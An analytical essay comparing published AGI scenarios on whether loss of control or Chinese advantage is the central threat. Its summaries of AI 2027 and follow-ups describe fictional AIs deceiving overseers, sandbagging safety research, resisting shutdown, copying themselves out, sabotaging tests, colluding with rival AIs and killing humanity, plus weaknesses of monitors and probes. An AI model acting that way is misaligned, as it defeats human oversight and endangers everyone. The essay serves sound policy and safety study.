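# Loss of control versus rival states as the central threat in AGI scenarios

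## The two threats and how a scenario ranks them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Since 2024, AI researchers, AI companies and defense think tanks have published scenarios about how it might arrive and what would follow. Two dangers recur: people lose control of an AI system, or a rival state, nearly always China, gains enough from AGI to dominate everyone else. Most authors mention both but disagree about which one determines the outcome. The audience for these scenarios includes governments. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the follow-up to *AI 2027* (2025), the best known scenario, say that the original, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance.

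### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, requires only human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, include superhuman ability in their definition and suspect that nobody may be able to tell when a company has crossed the threshold. The AI company Anthropic uses the term "transformative AI" instead.

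These differences matter because the two threats require different levels of AI capability. Thousands of copies of a system that only matches good engineers and hackers could shift the balance of power between two states. A system would probably need to be more capable than that to outwit every human who tries to switch it off. The bad ending of *AI 2027* therefore depends on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

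Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Developers train a network on examples and rewards and then watch how it behaves, rather than writing its goals in directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way this could go wrong. A company trains a model mostly to succeed at hard tasks and, to a lesser extent, to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest, so it rewards both, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies scored best. They call a model misaligned if it flatters its makers and covers up its failures, and adversarially misaligned if it understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to protect them.

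Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. In these scenarios it usually results from misalignment, but a misaligned system can still be under human control. For example, a company that notices its chatbot flatters users and retrains it has not lost control.

Rival-state advantage is the power an adversary state gains by developing or adopting advanced AI, even if that AI is not AGI. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that already have formidable systems, many of them cheap or free to download, and treats these systems as a serious and growing threat to US security.

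First-mover advantage is the stronger claim that the first state to reach AGI gains lasting power over those that come later. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that this might happen if AGI suddenly supplied a "wonder weapon", such as a skill at finding holes in enemy cyberdefenses great enough to make a single first strike decisive. He separately listed a slower shift, in which several militaries get AGI and the balance of power depends on how they adopt it.

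An author can therefore fear China without believing that moving first is decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line, and warns that China could offset weaker models by putting them to use faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. CNAS is even more doubtful that AGI is a prize in itself. A state that has AGI must still find valuable tasks it can do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and may sometimes fail to turn it into power.

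### Three kinds of document

A narrative scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of dated events. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Writers using this form must specify who does what and when, which lets readers check the predictions later. The form can also make a long chain of guesses seem more certain than any one of them warrants.

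A scenario set presents several alternative futures, usually without claiming which is most likely. Pavel and colleagues offer eight, sorted by how concentrated AGI development is and who gains from it. A policymaker can test a plan against each future and see where it fails. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, has that purpose. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI within five years. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank CFG, likewise draws general lessons about resilience, among them that present methods of human oversight may fall short as models grow more capable.

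In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and decide how to respond to an invented crisis while a facilitator gives them new facts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format used at RAND in which 10 to 16 players spend two hours on two turns, acting as the senior officials who advise the US president on security. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. An exercise can show how people reason once they accept a premise, but not how likely the premise is, because the designers chose it. Exercises can also inform written scenarios, as about 25 did for *AI 2027*.

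### Four tests for the ranking

The space a scenario gives to a danger is a poor guide to how it ranks that danger. *AI 2027* spends a good deal of space on Chinese spies, but its worst outcome has a different cause. Four questions are a better guide to a scenario's ranking.

- Ending: what directly causes the worst outcome?
- Decision: what is the choice at the turning point about?
- Assumption: which danger does the author treat as solved, or leave out?
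- Recommendations: which danger would the proposed measures reduce?

A hypothetical case illustrates both threats. An American company has the most capable AI system in the world and secretly uses it to design the next one. Chinese intelligence copies the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so China now has the model too.

In the version about China, the theft itself is the disaster. Within a month the model is running in Chinese data centers, where it does as its new owners ask and finds the weak points in American power and telephone networks. The United States loses its nine-month lead. The President could tighten export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but she keeps the trade open. Two years later Beijing takes Taiwan while the American fleet sits in port with its communications down. This version ends with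 a plea for guarded data centers, stricter chip controls and faster use of AI by the Pentagon.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the theft makes everyone rush. The model acquired unintended aims in training, and the stolen copy shares them. The company's researchers see signs of this and ask for a halt, but China is now only weeks behind, and the President decides to continue. Beijing continues too. Each system designs a successor that serves the system's own aims, and neither government can shut these successors down when it finally tries. This author also wants guarded data centers, along with tests for hidden aims and a deal that lets each country inspect the other's computing sites.

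In the China version, a state causes the ending by using an obedient AI system, the President's decision is about chips, and the recommendations are meant to protect the American lead. The author assumes that the model will obey whoever runs it. In the loss-of-control version, the AI systems cause the ending, the decision is whether to halt them, and most of the recommendations would make them easier to check. Here the author assumes, less obviously, that neither government defeats the other with its system before losing control of it. Both sets of recommendations include guarded data centers, so recommending them doesn't show which threat the author ranks higher. They are worth adopting whichever threat turns out to be larger.

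A good way to cross-check how a scenario ranks the two threats is to remove one and see whether the plot changes. The version centered on China stays the same even if the stolen model is perfectly aligned, so misalignment is at most a side risk there. In the loss-of-control version, the thief could be an American competitor instead and the story would still end badly, provided the competitor created the same time pressure.

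Published documents don't always fit the tests neatly. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* is not a recommendation, so only three of the tests apply to it. They made their proposals in the follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to hold back runaway AI progress. Anthropic discusses safety chiefly as something that a close race with China would damage, and the measures it asks for are about keeping the lead.

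Some authors do not rank the two threats. Mitre lists a wonder weapon and an AI that acts on its own among five problems, without ordering them by importance. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, treat human agency over AI and stability between states as interdependent, and say both are needed for people to benefit from the technology. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would put avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of either winning the race or slowing it.

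### What "central" can mean

Authors who call a threat central may mean that it is the most likely one. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as a "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they call the story one of many possible futures.

RAND's researchers more often choose scenarios by the size of the harm. Pavel and colleagues focus on the futures with the largest impact rather than the most probable ones, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can require a response. Smith and colleagues give a similar reason for building an exercise around loss of control. They concede that it is unclear how it would happen, but say that people often describe its potential scale as very large. Their choice of subject is therefore not evidence that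 RAND thinks loss of control is likely.

Anthropic chooses what to cover based on what a government can still change. Its two scenarios illustrate how policy now could shape the world of 2028, and it gives no probability for either. An author with this aim may leave out a worse danger because laws and spending would do little about it.

People who agree on the odds can still rank the threats differently if one ranks them by expected harm and another by how much of that harm policy could prevent. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of losing control of AI in the next ten years at 5 percent, with a harm of 100 units, and the chance of Chinese domination at 20 percent, with a harm of 10 units. One multiplies probability by harm, gets 5 units against 2, and ranks loss of control first. Her colleague multiplies harm by the reduction in probability that policy could achieve this year. He thinks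 chip controls could cut the chance of Chinese domination from 20 percent to 10, preventing 1 unit of expected harm, while the best available safety measures would only cut the chance of losing control from 5 percent to 4.5, preventing half a unit. He therefore ranks China first. She can accept all his figures and still rank loss of control first by her own measure.

The harm figures also depend on a moral choice. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, points out that national leaders owe special duties to their own citizens and also have a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. The more weight a strategist gives to the special duties, the more heavily a loss of American power counts. Cibralic would treat catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit on which strategies are permissible, rather than as one more harm to add up, and would let leaders favor their own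 citizens only within that limit. This seems to move loss of control up the ranking, but someone who expects a world under Beijing's rule to be permanent could apply the same limit to the threat from rival states.

### The main documents

The entries in the last column are based on the four tests if the document is a scenario, and on its stated purpose if it is not.

| Author and document | Date | Type | Central threat |
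|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Narrative scenario with two endings | Loss of control through misalignment |
| Pavel and colleagues, *Rise and Fall of Nations* | July 2025 | Set of eight scenarios | Varies by scenario |
| Smith and colleagues, *Infinite Potential* | 2025 | Report on four tabletop exercises | Loss of control, by the designers' choice |
| Frelinger and Mueller, *AGI Rideout* | 2026 | Strategy paper | Strategic disaster on the way to AGI |
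| Anthropic, *2028* | May 2026 | Set of two scenarios | Rival-state advantage |
| CNAS, *Red Lines* | June 2026 | Threat assessment | Rival-state advantage |
| CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* | August 2026 | Policy analysis | US–China rivalry, with loss of control as one of five mechanisms |

An author's employer does not predict the last column very well. RAND, which has a long history of defense work, built an exercise around rogue AI, while an AI company that describes its mission as a safe transition wrote the scenarios about China. The communities also share money and people. Smith and colleagues acknowledge gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all prominent funders of AI-safety work. RAND states that donors do not influence its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but philanthropic money can still affect how much attention a subject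 gets.

Influence also runs in the other direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues rate their fictional company's security on a RAND scale, and one of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Pavel and colleagues in turn cite *AI 2027* as a precedent for their own work. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), reports on a forum it held in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety group, on an agenda that included loss of control, misuse and proliferation. Think tanks and safety groups that agree about a danger have often read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

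## Scenarios in which misaligned AI is the central threat

In *AI 2027*, two fictional companies compete to build AGI. OpenBrain leads in the United States. DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of chips, because China has only about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that its researchers suspect is misaligned, and in the other it slows down to investigate. China influences almost every decision, usually by giving Americans a reason to hurry, but both outcomes depend on whether the most powerful AI systems are aligned.

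### The theft and the automation of research

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, by February 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. Agent-2 is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to steal the weights, copying about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers and finishing in under two hours.

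The theft alarms Washington more than it helps DeepCent, which still lacks chips and by August is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. The US and Chinese governments both move military forces around Taiwan.

OpenBrain uses AI to build better AI. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By June the company makes about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every month, and by September, with Agent-4, a year's worth every week.

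Two changes during these months weaken human control. The models stop reasoning in English and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers that engineers cannot read. OpenBrain also comes to rely on each model to supervise its successor, so the supervisor is always less capable than the system it checks. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful, if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English.

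In August, China is two months behind. American officials discuss an arms-control treaty for AI, but Chinese overtures fail because the White House would rather widen its lead. The White House tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. A much smaller group plans for a rogue AI, which the government considers unlikely.

### Agent-4 and the vote

Agent-4 emerges from training wanting, roughly, to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It doesn't try to escape from its data center. It does most of the work OpenBrain gives it, but plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4, its least trustworthy system, in charge of cybersecurity, partly because the company is so worried about Chinese spies.

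The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes, which look for patterns in a network's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to, but probes also raise false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide.

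At the turning point, the committee must decide whether to keep running a suspect AI system, and the main argument for doing so is competition with China. The committee votes 6–4 in both versions, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, although they do not endorse everything that follows from it.

The race ending depends on a close competitor, though not necessarily a Chinese one. OpenBrain's American competitors are further behind than DeepCent, releasing models in July that are close to what OpenBrain had in January. Without DeepCent, the committee could have paused for several months and probably stayed in first place.

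### If OpenBrain continues

In the *AI 2027* race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

By November China is three months behind. Its leader fears that advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the United States should stop when it is winning, and he agrees. A month earlier they had argued that the lead was too small to risk, and they now treat a larger lead as another reason to continue.

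In *AI 2027*, the American AI Agent-5 uses the rivalry with China to gain power. It tells the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons with AI, and the Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about America. Each side gives its AI more control over factories and weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

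In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. The following year they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both nations to flourish. It actually carries out a compromise between the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

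The United States is winning by every measure its officials care about, but its citizens die along with China's. The Chinese AI, rather than China, gets a share of the future. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say this AI may have had somewhat different goals from Agent-4's, but that they left out the details because it "didn't seem important".

### If OpenBrain slows down

The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins when OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict each other because they can no longer coordinate their lies. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret a neural network's inner workings and was hiding this to control its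 successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. He sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the Americans refuse. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them.

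Pressure from China makes this ending dangerous too. In April 2028, OpenBrain is about to rely on Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some of its researchers beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is too close behind. AI systems wrote most of the safety tests, so if the tests have missed something, nobody will know until it is too late. The Americans take a smaller risk than in the race ending, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

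DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings, but not because of the theft. AI 2027 describes Agent-2, the stolen model, as mostly aligned. DeepCent then trains more capable models with even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had before it caught Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it cannot stop to check without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership orders a quick fix that looks promising to everyone in the room.

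By June 2028 the next Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is advising the government and is part of its military. American diplomats say they can prove it is misaligned by examining its weights, but the Chinese suspect a trick. The Americans then give China tests to run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, but it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has probably been in charge of security at the data centers where they ran.

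In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what it could get for betraying the country. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so the AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In return for an extra few percent, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. Around 2030 protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that is obviously under American control.

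In this ending, China loses its independence without losing a war because the AI adviser its leaders trust most is pursuing its own goals. The United States does well because its AI tells it the truth. Its relative power still matters, since Safer-4 gets the larger share because it is stronger. In *AI 2027*, an advantage over a rival state benefits a country only if that country controls its AI. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, rather than the American public, directs Safer-4, and some of its members have fantasized about taking over the world. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

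### Why it might not matter who builds it first

A state that cannot control the superintelligence it builds gains no power by building it first. American officials make this argument in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. While deciding whether to shut down a suspect model, they reason that if the United States goes ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI will win rather than the United States or its rival.

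The argument that misaligned AI is the central threat is strongest if developers in both countries are likely to lose control of what they build. Suppose someone values a future under a controlled American AI at 100, a future under a controlled Chinese AI at 20, and loss of control at 0. If each country has a 5 percent chance of keeping control, an American victory is worth 5 points and a Chinese one is worth 1. Winning the race therefore gains 4 points, while raising the American chance of control from 5 to 15 percent would add 10 points to the value of an American victory. If each country instead has a 90 percent chance, an American victory is worth 90 points and a Chinese one 18. Winning the race then gains 72 points, and perfect safety would add only 10 more.

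The odds of control could also differ between the two countries. If they were 50 percent in America and 10 percent in China, an American victory would be worth 50 and a Chinese one 2. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is such a case, since OpenBrain's final system is aligned and DeepCent's is not. A reader could therefore accept all of the scenario's assumptions about the difficulty of alignment and still badly want the United States to win, because they expect American companies to be more careful. But in the race ending, OpenBrain spends about 3 percent of its computing power on alignment and fails, just as DeepCent does.

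The argument also assumes that AI escapes human control before either state can use an obedient system to defeat the other. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI improves. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first AI that programs better than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it plausible that the progress they describe for 2027 could take up to five times as long. Over five years, a country might defeat its rival with AI that was powerful but still obedient. Engineers would also have more time to find and correct misalignment. Both possibilities make loss of control less likely to decide the outcome. The exact date matters less than the speed of progress, and AI Futures Project expects many of the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035.

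Finally, a misaligned AI has to be about equally dangerous to everyone. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences, so it has no reason to treat its American makers better than anyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that researchers have no consensus on what goals early AGIs would have, and present Agent-4 as one specific hypothesis. A system that kept some distorted loyalty to its makers might be better for one country than another, and then it would matter a good deal who built it.

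### When several AIs compete

The AI Futures Project changed two assumptions for its 2026 scenario. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies."

China again steals Agent-2, and later steals Agent-4 with Agent-4's own help. In September 2027 Agent-4 realizes that OpenBrain may be about to discover its aims. It helps run the company's security, and it uses that role to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and to hide the evidence. At DeepCent it forms an alliance with the Chinese model, which is also misaligned. China's leaders think they have acquired a powerful tool, but they have given a rogue AI a refuge. The theft briefly puts China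 ahead of the United States but leaves the Chinese government with less control over its own AI.

Competition helps in some ways. An AI system from NeuroMorph removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. The deaths make the public and the government more willing to act when they learn about Agent-4. Elaris builds an aligned model, Elara-3, and the White House has it and Agent-4 test each other. Agent-4 confuses the results, but the President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

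Agent-4 has already hidden copies of itself around the world. It publishes its weights online and tells dozens of governments that the Americans shut it down for refusing to serve their bid for dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, start using it. Iran attacks an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China warn that they might respond to further American progress with nuclear weapons. Two misaligned AIs are driving much of this crisis, though to a defense planner it would look like a familiar one between hostile states.

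Those two AIs put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they bargain. The Chinese model gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The White House accepts the deal. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government, whose own AI has again betrayed it. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of the space it might have had.

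This ending closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but the resemblance is weak evidence that events tend to go that way. The lead author took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario and is unsure whether the similarity reflects something about the world or just a lack of imagination. He is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. He thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, finds the story a little too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and "won everything."

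### A stronger China with the same ending

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organization, gives conflict between states a larger role in its own scenarios. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, lists war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as routes to catastrophe, alongside loss of control and misuse by malicious actors. The paper's four scenarios are an internationally agreed halt, an American national project that races for control of AI, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher consider the risk unacceptable in all of them except the halt.

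Ranking the two threats can hide how a response to one may increase other risks. An American national project might make permanent Chinese rule less likely, but it could also provoke a war and leave less time to make the AI safe. Solving alignment would not be enough to prevent war or authoritarian rule, because both could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owners.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is one researcher's response to the AI 2027 scenario and does not represent the institute's views. He thinks Kokotajlo and colleagues underestimate both the competition and China. He expects the leading American companies to remain close competitors because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. He would not be surprised if China had caught up with the United States or even overtaken it by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its shortage of chips. He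 also thinks China may well have blockaded Taiwan by then.

He finds the theft less convincing. He thinks China's leaders are fairly comfortable following close behind and would rather use their spies to collect algorithms than sacrifice those spies to steal one set of weights. He doubts this changes the plot much, since signs that China was nationalizing its AI companies would cause similar alarm in Washington.

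MIRI's reviewer sees a stronger China mainly as a reason to expect that nobody will stop AI development in time, and does not rank it as the greater threat. He agrees that the present path probably ends in catastrophe, and in his most likely timeline humans lose control of the Earth mostly in 2028. He finds only the race ending realistic, because if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously enough to change course, because leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight when they needed a different kind of AI.

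### Read as a warning about China

Some readers have drawn a different lesson from *AI 2027*, most famously Vice President Vance. When the scenario came up in a May 2025 interview, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese AI.

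This is very close to the argument that persuades the Oversight Committee in the race ending. The worry is reasonable if only one country pauses, and the slowdown ending partly supports it, since DeepCent builds a misaligned superintelligence while OpenBrain is being careful. But Vance's fear of enslavement to Chinese AI seems to assume that Beijing would control its AI, which it never does in *AI 2027*.

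It is easy to read the text his way. For most of the story, the American characters worry much more about China than about their own systems. Even in the slowdown ending, the President adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose", and the story ends with the Chinese government gone and the United States in charge. A reader who began by fearing China could take this as proof that a determined American effort pays off. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, instead treats the arms race as important because it leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

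A related criticism is that scenarios like this one could help cause the race they describe. MIRI's reviewer agrees that it would be dangerous to assume countries must race or cannot make binding agreements. He still thinks forecasters should say what they expect, and he hopes that a shared understanding of why racing is a bad strategy will help people give it up.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had already said that the scenario was not a recommendation. They gave a fuller answer in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the world as spending a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the power of AI widely. The economy still roughly doubles every year during this period.

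China is therefore a partner in the solution rather than an opponent. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the dangers that the slowdown should reduce: losing control of AI, governments running out of time to make policy, power concentrated in a few countries and companies, and mass unemployment. Both Chinese and American dominance would count as concentrated power. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience would probably not listen.

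## Scenarios in which China's lead is the central threat

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its May 2026 paper presents two futures with such systems. In both, the systems do what their owners want, but the futures differ in how close China has come to the United States in AI.

### Two versions of 2028

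In the good future, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made American models harder to copy. Chinese chipmakers are still years behind. The few frontier companies are all American, and their models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months over China's. When one of them releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, while Chinese developers find foreign customers only in a few autocracies. Democracies use the best models to fix the security flaws that Chinese hackers would have exploited. Their lead attracts more allies and gives Beijing a reason to bargain over trade and AI rules.

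In the bad scenario, Washington leaves gaps in its export controls or loosens them. Chinese developers buy or smuggle American chips, or rent them in foreign data centers. They also use distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger ones. Their models are soon only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favor. Chinese military hackers break into more of the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries. Because American chips meet Chinese demand, China can export its own older chips. Huawei and Alibaba put these in cheap data centers around the world, especially in poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence over the markets that depend on them.

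Anthropic's scenario ends in 2028 with China strong and the United States exposed, though nobody has invaded Taiwan or surrendered. In the paper, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, with a gap of a few months. That is close to Anthropic's estimate for 2026, so the warning is largely about what happens if today's gap persists while models become far more capable. In the post introducing the paper, Anthropic goes further and describes Chinese companies catching up with America and even overtaking it.

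Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts, so in its view China can gain power even with weaker models. The fronts are intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption (who makes best use of them at home), global distribution (whose chips and models other countries run on) and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy). Anthropic considers intelligence the most important because it also drives adoption and sales. In the bad future, China is slightly behind on intelligence, ahead on adoption and gaining quickly on distribution. Anthropic leaves resilience aside, although a democracy could fail on that front without China doing anything.

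### What Beijing would do with better AI

The harm Anthropic stresses most is automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, which limits how much they can repress. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to do more than human staff could alone. Better AI would make such a system cheaper and more thorough. China also exports the technology, which helps other autocrats suppress dissent.

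Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It expects that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. Advanced AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in other technologies that matter in war.

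The cyber threat has the most concrete example. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it against American infrastructure. Such an attack would require neither AGI nor a large change in what Chinese hackers already do.

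Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, partly accepts this point in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI). Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities might oblige a developer to tell the government first, but it is unclear which companies the rules apply to and how serious a flaw must be to be covered. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of Firefox's systems were fairly well protected.

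### The four tests

China is the central threat in *2028* by all four tests. The bad ending comes from a government using AI that obeys it. The turning point is Washington's decision in 2026 on whether to tighten its controls. Anthropic assumes that whoever runs a model also controls it, and it recommends policies meant to preserve the American lead. Neither future would change if every AI system in the paper were perfectly aligned, but there would be no scenario without China.

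Like *AI 2027*, Anthropic expects AI models to help build their successors. In its account, a country with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so stay ahead. In *AI 2027*, however, the same process produces Agent-4. Anthropic describes who benefits from the process but leaves out the possibility that nobody controls the AI it produces.

The paper discusses safety mostly in terms of companies hurrying or people misusing models. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern whether a model will help a criminal, and are little evidence of whether its developer could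 stop a model with aims of its own.

Anthropic emphasizes the threat of a Chinese lead, though it was founded on AI safety, and it connects the two subjects. It argues that safety depends partly on which countries lead, because the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for it, and those rules will help determine whether it is safe.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, a ban on distilling its models and government help with selling American AI abroad. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine what the good future leaves out. A few American companies hold enormous power in that future, which Anthropic presents as a success. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a similar concentration of power in American hands is one of the remaining dangers.

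SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a January essay that democracies could abuse powerful AI too. He called for laws to protect civil liberties and for great caution with autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### The case for ranking China first

People who hold this view start from what they can already observe. China has the money, the researchers and the declared ambition to lead in AI. After DeepSeek's breakthrough releases, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. In 2026, CNAS counted more than one formidable Chinese developer. The Chinese government has a record of using AI for censorship, repression and hacking. Planners don't need to settle how neural networks acquire goals to expect the government to do more of this with better tools.

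Loss of control, by comparison, depends on several uncertain steps. An AI system would have to develop aims of its own, hide them from people looking for them, and defeat the people trying to stop it. Someone might reasonably conclude that a danger that may turn out to be small or easy to fix doesn't justify giving up an advantage over a known adversary.

Defenders of the China ranking can also argue that loss of control is not the only irreversible outcome. Dictatorships often fall when soldiers and police refuse to follow orders. A government whose enforcers are machines would not face that risk, and if it were also the world's strongest power, no other state could remove it. Such a government might last for a very long time. On this view, the two threats are closer in severity than they first appear, so the difference in their probability matters more.

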